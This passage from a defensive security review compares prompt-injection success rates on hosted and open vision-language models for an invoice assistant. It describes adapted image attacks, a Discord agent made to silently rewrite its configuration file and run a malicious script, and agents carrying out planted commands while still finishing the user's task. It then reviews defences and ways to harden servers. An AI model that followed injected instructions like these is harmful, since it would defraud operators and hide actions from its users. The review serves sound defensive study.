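Chen, Tsai and colleagues also measured what attackers could achieve with less effort. The table shows tool-call rates for three levels of effort: a plain instruction describing the attacker's goal, a line from a library of 32 phrasings based on earlier successes, and a line adapted to the model and document.

| Model | Plain instruction | Ready-made line | Adapted line |
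|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 6% | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 6% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 75% | 85% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24% | 85% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0% | 82% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 1% | 51% | 85% |

With plain instructions, injection rates average 9% for the hosted models and 8% for the open ones, so a study that tested only these would have found no difference. Ready-made lines raise the averages to 29% for the hosted models and 73% for the open ones. With adaptation, the gap narrows again, because the open models were already close to the maximum while Claude and GPT-5.5 had much more room to rise.

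The middle column is probably the most relevant to ordinary invoice fraud. Someone who sends the same fake invoice to a thousand companies has no reason to make 1,600 attempts on one of them. Claude and GPT-5.5 resist that kind of attacker well, but the three open models do not. The ready-made rates may be slightly too high for new documents, because the library drew on lines discovered during the adaptive runs.

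Successful attacks on the hosted models took a median of 17 rounds (544 tries) for Claude, 12 rounds for GPT-5.5 and one for Gemini. For the open-weight models, the median was one round for Qwen3-VL-32B, three for InternVL and 12 for Qwen3.6-27B. An attacker who practises on a hosted model has to pay for each try. Unlike a search on a downloaded model, these tries also leave a record with the provider, which may notice hundreds of similar images from one account.

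### When the attacker has to guess

The adapted rates are for an attacker who can practise on the target model with the same document and question. To test what happens when the attacker guesses the wrong model, Chen, Tsai and colleagues took the lines they had adapted to Claude and used them on the other two hosted models. The attack succeeded in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini, a little under half the rates when the lines were adapted to those models directly.

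Another test kept the same model but placed each line on a different document and changed the user's question. The rates were 30% for GPT-5.5 and 56% for Gemini, about two-thirds of the original rates. This test is closer to the situation of someone attacking a company that runs an unmodified Qwen3-VL-32B, who can download the model but has to guess what the clerk will ask. The researchers didn't run either transfer test on the open models, so it is unknown whether their rates would also fall to about two-thirds of the original.

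A clerk might notice the added line. When the line had almost no contrast with the page, the attack always failed on Claude and GPT-5.5 but still succeeded in 77% of cases on Gemini. The contrast test didn't include open models, but Zhu's faint lettering worked on one of them, LLaVA-NeXT-72B, so an operator shouldn't rely on clerks to spot an attack.

Injection rates may also depend on how the application passes the image to the model. In these tests, the image was always part of the user's message, as it is when a clerk uploads a scan. If the assistant instead fetches the scan from a folder, some APIs can label it as tool output. Chen, Tsai and colleagues did not test this case, but they expect the attack to work less often because developers train models to give tool outputs less authority than user messages.

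### A hosted model inside a company's own agent

A hosted model can also leave a company's own machines exposed. OpenClaw is an AI agent that people install on their computers and connect to a model of their choice. Chen, Tsai and colleagues simulated an OpenClaw agent that answers messages in a public channel on Discord, a chat platform. The agent's standing instructions tell it not to follow commands in outside content, and the software adds warnings around strangers' messages.

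The attacker was an ordinary member of the channel who wanted the agent to overwrite one of its configuration files. OpenClaw loads these files into its standing instructions each time it starts, so a sentence planted there would have the same authority as the owner's instructions. The attack also had to leave no visible reply in the channel.

Even after a long adaptive search, typed messages alone never succeeded against GPT-5.5 and succeeded in 32% of cases against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adding an adapted image to the typed message raised the rates to 90% for GPT-5.5 and 100% for Gemini. One image and one message also caused a real OpenClaw agent running Gemini to download and run a malicious script.

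The 90% rate for GPT-5.5 is nearly double its rate in the document test. A likely reason is that the attacker supplied both the message and the image, so the injected instructions didn't have to compete with a clerk's question. The invoice company would face a similar situation if it let suppliers write to the assistant through a web portal. Both models in this test were hosted, so the test doesn't compare hosted models with open ones.

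### Evidence from typed text

The remaining comparisons rely mainly on commands in typed text. Models are often more likely to follow typed commands than the same commands in images, so these rates are poor estimates of the risk from a scanned invoice, though they are more useful for comparing models.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2, which it considers probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026. None of the 31 public attacks ever hijacked it. When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American hosted ones. This search covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack. The hosted models also ran with their providers' safeguards, while the open-weight models had none added. The comparison is realistic for an operator who adds no safeguards, but it doesn't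 show how much of the hosted models' lead comes from the models themselves.

CAISI also found DeepSeek's open-weight models more vulnerable to hijacking than leading American models. *AutoPI* (2026) compared a locally run Qwen3.6-35B with the hosted Claude Haiku 5.5, with no defences around either model. Attacks not adapted to the models succeeded in 10.4% of scenarios on Qwen and 4.1% on Haiku.

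Three larger tests gave more mixed results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a public competition in which 464 people tried to make AI agents do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, hide it from the user. The organisers later replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed attacks against an agent running GPT-5.1, then used them unchanged on other agents in 14 fields, including finance. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted commands in the files and program output that agents read during command-line work.

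| Test | Most resistant hosted model | Least resistant hosted model | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, all attempts | Claude Opus 4.5: 0.5% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 8.5% | Kimi K2 Thinking: 4.8% |
| Competition, replayed successes | Claude Opus 4.5: 2.5% | Nova 1 Premier: 51% | Kimi K2 Thinking: 30%; Qwen3-VL-235B: 53% |
| Agents in 14 fields | GPT-5.5: 17.7% | Gemini 3 Pro: 55.7% | GPT-OSS-120B: 28.5%; DeepSeek V4 Pro: 41.7% |
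| Command-line work | Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-Nano: 8.4% | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: 41.9% | From 10.4% (Qwen3-4B) to 29.9% (Llama-3.2-3B) |

In every row, the most resistant hosted model had a lower injection rate than all the open models shown, but the least resistant hosted model had a higher rate than at least one of them. Whether a model is hosted is therefore a poor guide to its resistance unless the company knows which model it would get. Hosting was also a poor guide to jailbreak resistance, which varied more within each group than between hosted and open models.

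The last row leaves out Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the lowest rate at 3.2%. Many of its runs ended early because they reached a spending limit, and Nguyen, Guo and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence that the model resists injection. Across all 19 models in their test, the average rate was 20.2% for the seven open models and 19.2% for the 12 hosted ones. These averages are weak evidence about frontier models because the hosted group includes old and small models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

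A small open model can be compromised less often than a much more capable hosted one. Qwen3-4B was compromised in 10.4% of runs and Gemma-3-27B in 13.8%, compared with 26.3% for GPT-5. GPT-5 often treated a planted command as a necessary step in its work and carried it out alongside the user's task. It still completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a user who checked only the finished work would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

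A low injection rate can also reflect weak ability. GPT-OSS-120B looks fairly resistant in the table, but it completed only 36.2% of ordinary tasks without an attack, and Chen, Liu and colleagues found that it often tried to carry out an attack but failed to finish it. Operators should therefore compare models on ordinary tasks as well as on injection rates.

In the competition's replays, none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3-VL-235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but those that had beaten Claude worked on the other models in 44% to 81% of cases. Attackers therefore gain little by practising on an open model before targeting the strongest hosted one, but an operator's open model is likely to be vulnerable to any attack that beats the strongest hosted model.

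Eight of the competition's 41 scenarios used screenshots, which makes them more like the invoice assistant. In those scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro's injection rate was 16.2%, nearly double its rate with text-based tools, while Claude Opus 4.5's was 1.1%. The organisers asked providers to switch off their additional filters, so the competition measured the models alone.

### The software around the model

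Some of the differences between models may come from the software that connects them to tools. Chen, Liu and colleagues ran the same attacks on GPT-5.2 in two agent programs. The attacks succeeded in 46.7% of cases with OpenAI's Agents SDK and 35.6% with OpenClaw. In OpenClaw, the success rate against the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro was only six percentage points higher than against GPT-5.2, but 24 points higher than against GPT-5.5.

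On finance tasks, the closest to the invoice assistant's work, the gap was wider. The attacks succeeded in 15.5% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 54.8% on DeepSeek, both running in OpenClaw. The rate on Gemini 3 Pro was 60.0%, but that model ran in Google's own agent software, so the comparison doesn't separate the model's effect from the software's.

These rates also include attacks that a fake supplier couldn't carry out, such as changing a tool's description or the instruction files, called skills, that an agent loads for particular jobs. Attacks through skills succeeded 83.3% of the time against GPT-5.4, compared with only 22.2% for attacks through ordinary data, such as emails and documents.

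Changing the software had an even larger effect in the command-line tests. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues took 456 cases in which an attack had succeeded in a simple agent program and repeated them with the same models in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 of the attacks (22%) worked again. A rate from a paper therefore may not apply to a company's own assistant, even if it runs the same model.

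### What a low rate means after 200 tries

Claude Opus 4.5's 0.5% in the competition sounds close to safe, but it is the rate for a single attempt. If an attacker makes 200 attempts and each has an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)²⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5%, the attacker would reach about the same chance after 11 attempts. If a company's assistant can change bank details, one successful injection may be enough to lose a payment. A more resistant model gives staff more chances to notice failed attempts before one succeeds, but only if someone is monitoring for them.

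Real attempts are not fully independent. In January 2025, CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* tested attacks with five malicious goals on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. Some goals were much harder to achieve than others, and repeating the same attack could not fully make up for that.

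The 63% figure may therefore be too high for an attacker who keeps sending the same invoice and too low for one who learns from failures. In the same study, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute raised the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11% to 81% by writing new attacks specifically for it. That model is now old, but adapting the attacks had a similar effect on Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the image tests.

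The competition's rates also come from unusually well-informed attackers. Participants could see the conversation, knew which action they had to trigger and saw the model's response to each attempt. A fraudster who emails invoices usually knows none of this, though practising on a copy of the company's model can make up for some of it.

### Missing comparisons

No published study appears to compare how often current injection attacks succeed against LLaVA, the best-known open design, and against a frontier model. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) attacked a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA and succeeded up to 94% of the time, but the goal was only to make the model misjudge whether a picture matched its caption. *VSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2025) tested a medical version of LLaVA alongside Llama 3.2 Vision and GPT-4o. It reported standardised vulnerability scores, which can rank models but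 don't measure how often attacks succeed.

The evidence on compressed models is also incomplete. *MOMAT* (2026) describes compressed text models as especially vulnerable to jailbreaks and prompt injection, because compression makes them more likely to mistake hostile wording for harmless wording. That is a reason for concern about a 4-bit VLM, but it doesn't show how often such a model would follow commands in images. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in a compressed format, but with 8 bits per weight and only on text.

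The hosted results are also out of date, because Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since the image tests. *AutoPI* left out Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 because attacking them hundreds of times per scenario would have cost too much. Open-weight developers have released new models too, so the gap could now be wider or narrower than the one between 47% and 94%.

The invoice company would benefit most from comparing a hosted model behind its provider's filters with an open model behind the company's own filters and tool limits. *Repeat-After-Me* tested its image attacks on open models without these protections. Its injection rates of 85% to 100% for tool calls therefore apply to an unfiltered model whose tool calls are not checked, a setup that a company can avoid.

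## Which safeguards can be added to the model, its inputs and its outputs?

The invoice company can add a safeguard to the incoming scan, the vision encoder, the language model or the answer. Most of these safeguards work against either calculated pixel changes or written instructions, but not both. Many studies test a safeguard only with attacks built for an unprotected model, so their results show how it performs against an attacker who doesn't know it is there.

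### Blurring, compressing and cleaning the image

Blurring weakens calculated pixel changes because they are small and vary from one pixel to the next. Suppose an attack moves each colour value up or down by 8, and the server averages every block of four pixels. If the changes are independent, the typical change after averaging is 8 ÷ √4 = 4. A printed letter has dark strokes several pixels wide, so the same averaging only softens its edges. Enough blurring to make the letter unreadable would also make an invoice total in the same size of type unreadable.

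Adding random noise to pictures can block attacks, but it also makes the model less accurate. In *ARGUS*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) attached a block of printed instructions to pictures and then covered everything with heavy noise. On InternVL3.5-8B, the noise reduced the attack's success rate from 8.6% to zero, but it also reduced the model's accuracy on pictures without an attack from 65.5% to 42.8%.

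A more elaborate treatment, DiffPure, adds a little noise to an image, then reconstructs the image with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, 2025) tested it on images designed to make MiniGPT-4 continue provocative text in a toxic way.

| Image given to MiniGPT-4 | Toxic answers | Toxic answers after DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
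| Ordinary picture | 34.8% | – |
| Picture with random noise | 44.1% | 44.3% |
| Attack, up to 16 of 255 | 53.6% | 45.0% |
| Attack, up to 32 of 255 | 59.4% | 45.5% |
| Attack, up to 64 of 255 | 67.2% | 44.5% |

DiffPure reduced the effect of even the strongest attack to about that of random noise. But random noise alone made MiniGPT-4 more toxic, and DiffPure leaves some noise behind. Wang, Zuo and colleagues therefore retrained the vision encoder on noisy pictures, using 2,000 safety examples and 4,467 ordinary ones. This took about three hours on one data-centre graphics processor. With the retrained encoder, DiffPure cut the rate of toxic replies from 53.7% to 13.6% for attacks that changed pixel values by up to 32 out of 255. On LLaVA-1.5, the same combination cut the rate from 62.5% to 43.9%, almost exactly the retrained model's rate for ordinary pictures. LLaVA's score on a general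 test of image understanding fell from 33.0 to 30.3.

The attack method used to make these images does not account for DiffPure. An attacker who knew about DiffPure might have prepared for it. Liu and Lao took a similar precaution when they added slight noise while calculating their images, so that the attack would survive the rounding of colour values when they saved the files.

Chen, Tsai and colleagues tested simpler defences against written instructions. They measured how often the lines they had adapted to three hosted models in *Repeat-After-Me* still triggered the attacker's tool call with a defence in place. In three of the defences, another model, GPT-5-mini, transcribed the page using text recognition (OCR), and the target model received the transcript along with the image.

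| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Low-quality JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving the resolution, then enlarging | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Transcript with suspected injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same transcript plus a warning about the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Full transcript between two warnings | 21% | 6% | 5% |

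Reduced resolution protected GPT-5.5 well but Gemini poorly, probably because Gemini is better at reading degraded text. When the attacker's line of text was 8 pixels high, the attack succeeded in 5% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 76% on Gemini. An attacker could respond to blurring by using larger type. Chen, Tsai and colleagues did not adapt the attack to any of these defences or test any open-weight models, so the table is only a rough guide for an operator of Qwen3-VL.

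### Screening the words in an image

Removing suspected injections from the transcript helped less than adding warnings, probably because the target model still received the original image, including the line that GPT-5-mini had removed. For screening to work, the application has to withhold the whole image when the screen finds an instruction, or send the model only the filtered transcript.

Relying on the transcript brings back the problem that models tend to obey typed commands more readily than printed ones. The invoice company could avoid this by using the transcript for screening and then discarding it, provided its model reads scans accurately enough without it.

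Existing tools for screening text vary widely in quality. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them on the open-weight Kimi-K2.6, using typed documents with planted commands. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 71.4% of the time. PromptLocate, which tries to find and delete the commands, made no difference. DataSentinel, which blocks suspicious documents, lowered the rate to 58.9%. DataFilter, which rewrites documents, lowered it to 17.9%, but the share of documents the model understood correctly fell from 96% to 87%. None of these tools can detect a purely pixel-based attack.

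An image-editing model can also erase the instructions. Lu and colleagues found that this stopped every attack on Qwen2-VL-7B, but it took almost 13 seconds per picture. On InternVL3.5-8B, accuracy on pictures without an attack fell from 65.5% to 57.2%. Editing is also a poor choice for invoices because the model might change a digit when it repaints part of a page.

### Replacing the vision encoder

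Input treatment tries to remove an attack before the vision encoder processes the image. The operator can instead use an encoder whose output changes less when somebody alters the pixels. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, developed a training method called FARE that produces such an encoder for LLaVA. For each training image x, it minimises this loss:

L(φ, x) = max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖², over all z with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε

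Here φ₀ is the original CLIP encoder, φ is the new one, and z is a copy of the clean image x with no colour value changed by more than ε. In each round, the software searches for the z that moves the new encoder's output furthest from the original encoder's output for x. It then adjusts the new encoder to reduce that distance. Because the original encoder's output is the target, LLaVA's projector and language model can use the new encoder without retraining. The process takes about 0.2% of the computation needed to train CLIP.

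Schlarmann and colleagues made two versions, with ε = 2/255 and ε = 4/255, and tested both in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The attacks in the table could change each colour value by up to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Test | Original CLIP | FARE, ε = 2/255 | FARE, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption score, clean images | 115.5 | 109.9 | 102.4 |
| Caption score under attack | 3.1 | 31.0 | 40.9 |
| Questions about text in images, clean | 37.1% | 31.9% | 27.6% |
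| Questions about text in images, under attack | 0.0% | 9.1% | 10.9% |
| Attacker's exact sentence appears | 100% | 2.0% | 0% |

This is stronger evidence than most defences have. The attacker had full access to the protected model and ran 10,000 steps per image, so the attack was adapted to the defence. One of the six target sentences was a formatted request to send an email, similar to those in the earlier image hijacks on LLaVA. The stronger version never produced a target sentence in 150 attempts, so the true success rate is probably below 2%.

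However, LLaVA still scored low under attack, so the attacker could still make it give wrong answers. For the invoice company, a wrong total is less dangerous than an account number chosen by the attacker, but it is still an error. With the stronger encoder, LLaVA also loses about a quarter of its accuracy on text in clean images, which is a serious drawback for software that reads invoices.

FARE gives some protection against image changes larger than those it was trained on. When a jailbreak image could alter colour values by up to 16 out of 255, LLaVA complied with 24 of 40 harmful requests using the original encoder and 15 using the stronger FARE encoder. With an unaltered image and the same FARE encoder, it complied with 13. When the limit was raised to 64, it complied with 36 using the original encoder and 23 using the FARE encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues warn that better jailbreak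 attacks might do more damage.

A robust encoder probably does little against a legible sentence in an image. FARE trains the new encoder to represent clean images, including any words printed in them, much as CLIP does. Its published encoder fits only models built on the same version of CLIP, so an operator of Qwen3-VL or InternVL would have to apply the training method to that model's own encoder. *Sim-CLIP* (2024) describes a later method for CLIP that also reduced the success rate of targeted attacks from 100% to 0% at 4 of 255. Under attacks of up to 8 of 255, its caption scores were up to 7.6 points higher than those of earlier robust encoders.

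### Retraining the model to refuse

An operator can train a VLM on harmful requests paired with suitable refusals to restore the refusals it lost when its developers added vision. VLGuard, a dataset by Zong and colleagues, has 2,000 training images, about half of them harmful. Each harmful image has one question and an answer that explains the problem. Each harmless image has one acceptable question and one harmful one, so the model has to consider the question as well as the image.

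Zong and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard and 5,000 of LLaVA's ordinary training examples. The retraining took less than an hour on two data-centre graphics processors.

| Requests the model did not refuse | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests printed in an image (FigStep) | 90.4% | 0.0% |
| Harmful questions about harmless images | 87.5% | 0.9% |
| Questions about harmful images | 72.6% | 0.2% |
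| Typed harmful requests that dictate how the answer starts | 78.3% | 13.1% |
| Harmless questions that sound dangerous | 91.2% | 80.8% |

The last row shows the main drawback, since a useful model should answer all of those questions. When Zong and colleagues left the ordinary examples out of the training data, the model answered only 41.6% of the questions. The images in VLGuard were essential, because after safety training on text alone, LLaVA refused typed requests but FigStep still worked 87.0% of the time.

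Zong and colleagues reported that VLGuard training caused almost no loss of general ability, with LLaVA's average score on image tests rising from 61.4 to 62.8. But Wang, Zuo and colleagues found that the training lowered LLaVA's score on one of these tests from 33.0 to 28.8. When the image was unrelated to the text, a case VLGuard doesn't cover, LLaVA's rate of toxic answers fell only from 57.7% to 50.3%, and MiniGPT-4's rose from 34.8% to 41.3%.

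VLGuard training also offers limited protection against adversarial images. Images with pixel values changed by up to 32 out of 255 made the retrained LLaVA give toxic answers in 70.4% of cases. In their own tests, Zong and colleagues found that adversarial images made their retrained models more harmful, though still less harmful than the originals. Retraining did make an automated search for jailbreaks that used only the models' answers much less successful.

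This training, like the refusals a model already has, can deter a clerk who asks for help with a fraud, but it does little about a fake invoice.

### Warnings in the system prompt

The easiest defence to add is a sentence in the system prompt telling the model to treat words in images as data. It needs no access to the weights, but its effect varies widely between models. In Chen, Tsai and colleagues' tests, this warning reduced the rate of successful tool calls from 85% to 14% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 47% to 11% on Claude Opus 4.7, but only from 47% to 36% on GPT-5.5. With a stricter warning, which told the model to call a tool only when the user explicitly asked, the rate on GPT-5.5 was 46%.

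The wording of a defensive prompt can make an attack more successful. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL-7B a general warning about prompt injection, and the attack's success rate fell from 25.1% to 10.7%. When they instead told the model to ignore all instructions in the image, the rate rose to 31.5%. They suspect that this instruction drew the model's attention to the planted text. The general warning also lowered accuracy on clean images from 49.6% to 42.7%.

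A warning is worth trying, but only if the exact model is tested before and after the warning is added. The warning can't be the only defence, because adapted images usually got past OpenClaw's built-in warnings.

### Steering the model's internal activations

A system prompt can add a written instruction to favour the user's requests. ARGUS, a defence developed by Lu and colleagues, instead changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, while it writes an answer. To build ARGUS, they recorded activations as Qwen2-VL-7B processed answers that followed the user's instructions and answers that followed a planted instruction. A simple classifier could distinguish the two sets of activations almost perfectly in most of the model's layers.

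The classifier gives each activation vector a a score, w · a + b, which is positive when the model is following the attacker. ARGUS then moves the activation in the opposite direction:

a′ = a − αw, with α = max(0, (w · a + b + τ) / ‖w‖²)

This choice of α lowers the score to −τ, which is safely on the user's side, and changes nothing if the score is already that low. ARGUS uses a fixed, stronger push for the first token. Lu and colleagues also searched for a direction that interfered as little as possible with ordinary answers.

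ARGUS uses two more classifiers. One checks an early layer for signs of an injection and switches the steering on only if it finds them. The other checks a later layer at the end of the answer, and if the model still appears to be following the attacker's instructions, ARGUS replaces the answer with a refusal.

The attack's success rate fell from 25.1% to 0.1% on Qwen2-VL-7B and from 8.6% to zero on InternVL3.5-8B. On Qwen2-VL-7B, accuracy on clean pictures stayed at 49.6%, and each answer took only 3 milliseconds longer. Without the final check, the success rate was 4.3%. Lu and colleagues also tried retraining the model to prefer the user's instructions, which cut the success rate to 2.3% but lowered accuracy on clean pictures to 40.7%.

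The test was easy for ARGUS in some respects. Every attack used the same opening phrase and asked the model to print ten random characters. The planted text was always in a white block beside the picture, while clean pictures had no such block. The first classifier made no mistakes on the test set, but it may partly have learned to detect the block. Invoices also contain a lot of printed text on a white background, so the company would have to train the classifiers on its own documents and check for false alarms.

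Lu and colleagues also assumed that the attacker had no access to the model's weights, and they tested no attack adapted to ARGUS. With a popular open-weight model, an attacker could train similar classifiers on a downloaded copy and look for an image that evades them.

ARGUS, FARE and VLGuard training all require access to the model's weights or activations. The developer of a hosted model can use these methods, but its customers normally can't. A company that self-hosts an open-weight model can apply them itself, which is a security advantage if it has someone able to do the work and retest the model.

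### Guard models that accept images

A guard model is separate from the assistant, so an operator can add one without changing the assistant. Meta's Llama Guard 4 checks the text and images in a user's request, and the assistant's answer, against a list of hazards such as violent crime and hate speech. LlavaGuard, an academic model, judges images against a written safety policy that the operator can adjust. Google's ShieldGemma 2 checks images for sexual, violent or dangerous content. LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2 judge only images, so they can't check a written answer.

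Guard models are useful mainly against misuse. If a clerk uploads a jailbreak image, a guard that checks only the text of the answer may recognise instructions for writing malware, however the image was made. A guard that also receives the image is itself a VLM, so an attacker could try to calculate pixel changes that deceive both the guard and the model it protects.

Guard models also make mistakes. Zong and colleagues ran an early, text-only version of Llama Guard on LLaVA's training data and expected that it had missed some harmful examples. Each guard needs memory and adds a delay, which may matter to a company with a single graphics card.

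Guard models that screen for violence, hatred and sexual material are not built to detect prompt injection. Such a model can approve a printed request to change a supplier's account number even when it works as intended. To protect against these requests, the company needs a tool that looks for instructions in outside content, or a rule that limits what the assistant can do with them.

### Showing untrusted text to the model as an image

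Zhang, Baroian and colleagues based a defence called Pictionary on the difference between typed commands and commands shown in images. The application converts untrusted text, such as an email or the output of a tool, into a picture of black letters on a white background. The operator's and user's instructions remain typed. The model can still read the email, but it is less likely to follow commands in it.

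In an initial experiment, six models received harmless instructions, either typed or in an image. All six followed either kind almost every time when it appeared alone. When a typed instruction conflicted with one in an image, the models were between 2 and 300 times as likely to follow the typed one.

Zhang, Baroian and colleagues then tested the defence against adaptive attacks. Two automated systems searched for wording that would succeed, including wording designed for the image version, and seven experts spent a total of 144 hours doing the same. The test cases were banking tasks for an AI agent, and a case counts as compromised in the table if any of the resulting attacks succeeded.

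| Model | Untrusted text typed | Untrusted text as an image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 (open-weight) | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

The defence helped every model, but the benefit ranged from very large to almost nothing. It cut the compromise rate of Kimi-K2.6, the only open-weight model in this test, by about half, to 40%. That is still far too high for an assistant that can change bank details without a human check.

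Sending text as images lowered the three tested models' scores on customer-service tasks by no more than about two percentage points. On programming tasks, Kimi-K2.6 did as well as before, but GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 10 and 9 points, because one misread character can spoil a change to a program. Misreading an account number carries a similar risk. Sending text as images also cost more, but the total bill never more than doubled.

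Training seems to explain why typed commands succeed more often than commands printed in images. Developers teach models to follow instructions mainly with typed examples, while images usually appear as something to describe or answer questions about. In tests on Qwen3.5-9B, training the base model to follow instructions raised the success rate of typed injections from 2.4% to 69.0%, but the rate for injections in images rose only from zero to 4.8%.

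This also means further training can remove the protection. When Zhang, Baroian and colleagues trained three open-weight models on harmless instructions printed in images, the success rate of injections in images rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. Developers who train models to work from screenshots could unintentionally have the same effect. If the invoice company trains its assistant on forms that contain instructions, it should repeat its injection tests afterwards.

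Pictionary offers no protection when the untrusted content is already an image, such as a scanned invoice. In these tests the attacker chose only the words, while the defender controlled their size, colour and position. Someone who forges an invoice controls all of these, and the adapted images in *Repeat-After-Me* usually succeeded on open-weight models. Models may be less likely to follow instructions printed in an image than typed ones, but a determined attacker can still succeed.

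The invoice company could still use the method for the emails that accompany invoices, and for PDF invoices that contain typed text. The application would send the model a picture of the page instead of extracting the text. The application would then have to compare any account number the model reads with the original text, since the model might misread a digit.

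## Which safeguards can be placed around the model?

Safeguards in the model and its inputs let some attacks through. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attackers succeeded at least once against every one of the 13 frontier models tested in the public competition. Operators therefore have to assume that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions, and limit the consequences. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) give a rule for this in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*: once a model has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. Ordinary software can enforce this rule regardless of how the model behaves.

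### Who can reach the server

The inference server should listen only on a private address, or on localhost if the web interface runs on the same machine. This keeps outsiders from connecting, but a compromised laptop is already inside the network, so the server also has to authenticate its callers.

vLLM's built-in API key isn't enough for this. According to vLLM's *Security*, the key protects only routes that begin with /v1, /v2 or /inference. Anyone who can connect can use other routes without a key to run the model, pause it or even update its weights. vLLM's developers recommend a reverse proxy, a program that receives every request first and passes on only the approved kinds. The invoice company's proxy could allow the chat route alone, require a login and limit how many requests each person sends.

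The company needs a firewall even if everything runs on one machine. vLLM's processes communicate through a PyTorch component that can open a port on every network interface. The firewall should block all incoming connections except those to the API.

Departments that share a server also need protection from each other. vLLM saves time by reusing its work on prompts that begin the same way, so an employee could guess the start of a colleague's prompt and check whether the answer arrives faster. The difference is almost perfectly detectable when the prompts share their first eight tokens. Adding a different secret value, which vLLM calls a cache salt, to each department's requests prevents this.

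An application can also give each image an identifier, which vLLM uses to look up its earlier processing of that image. If the company used invoice numbers as identifiers, invoices numbered 1001 from two suppliers would share a cache entry, and the assistant could answer questions about one invoice using the other. Random identifiers avoid this problem.

### What the server can reach

Once the weights are on its disk, the inference server rarely needs to start a connection. It doesn't need access to the payment database either, because the application does the lookups. If a firewall blocks every connection the server tries to start, an intruder can't use the server to explore the network, as the attacker did on the LMDeploy decoy, or to send out stolen files.

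Some applications need the server to download images. vLLM can restrict downloads to a list of approved domains, and the operator should also turn off redirects, since an approved site could otherwise forward the server to an internal address. Attackers have found ways past the domain check. In an example from OSV, a forged request sends false readings to an internal management service and destabilises the installation. The firewall should therefore also block internal addresses and the cloud metadata service. The invoice company's clerks upload the pictures themselves, so its proxy can reject any request that contains an image's web address.

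These rules don't cover the clerk's browser, which can leak data by loading an image from an address in the model's answer. Willison (2023) warns in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* that a link can also leak data when the user clicks it. The web interface should show addresses as plain text and load no outside images.

vLLM also has an optional demonstration tool that runs code written by the model. The code runs in a container, but by default the container may be able to reach the company's network, so a planted instruction could lead to an attack on internal services. An invoice assistant has no use for this tool.

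### Opening files safely

A flaw in an image decoder gives an attacker the permissions of whatever program opened the file. If that program is the web interface, it may hold the database password. The company can instead decode each upload in a short-lived process with no passwords, no network access and a memory limit. The process should return raw pixels rather than another compressed file. Otherwise, an attacker who took over the decoder could use it to send a malicious file to the next program.

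*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), written by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, similarly recommends running the model itself inside a hardened container or virtual machine.

The company should turn off every format it doesn't need. Accepting only JPEG and PNG would have blocked the FlashPix attack on Pillow, provided the software checked each file's contents and not just its name. Staff would have to convert iPhone photographs to one of those formats, though. Rejecting video would have blocked the attack that took over vLLM. The company can also lower vLLM's limit on image size, which by default is far above what a scanned invoice needs.

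The attack on the LMDeploy decoy showed that monthly patching is too slow, so somebody must be able to update the server, or switch it off, on the day an advisory appears. But NSA and its partners also advise organisations to evaluate a new version of a model fully before putting it into service. For updates to the software around the model, a reasonable compromise is to run an automatic test on a small set of invoices and keep the previous version ready in case the update fails.

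### Logging images and answers

NSA and its partners recommend logging inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, with automatic alerts for unusual activity such as frequent or repetitive inputs. For a VLM, the input includes the image. Without the image in the log, an investigator may be unable to tell whether a wrong account number came from a misreading, a planted sentence or altered pixels.

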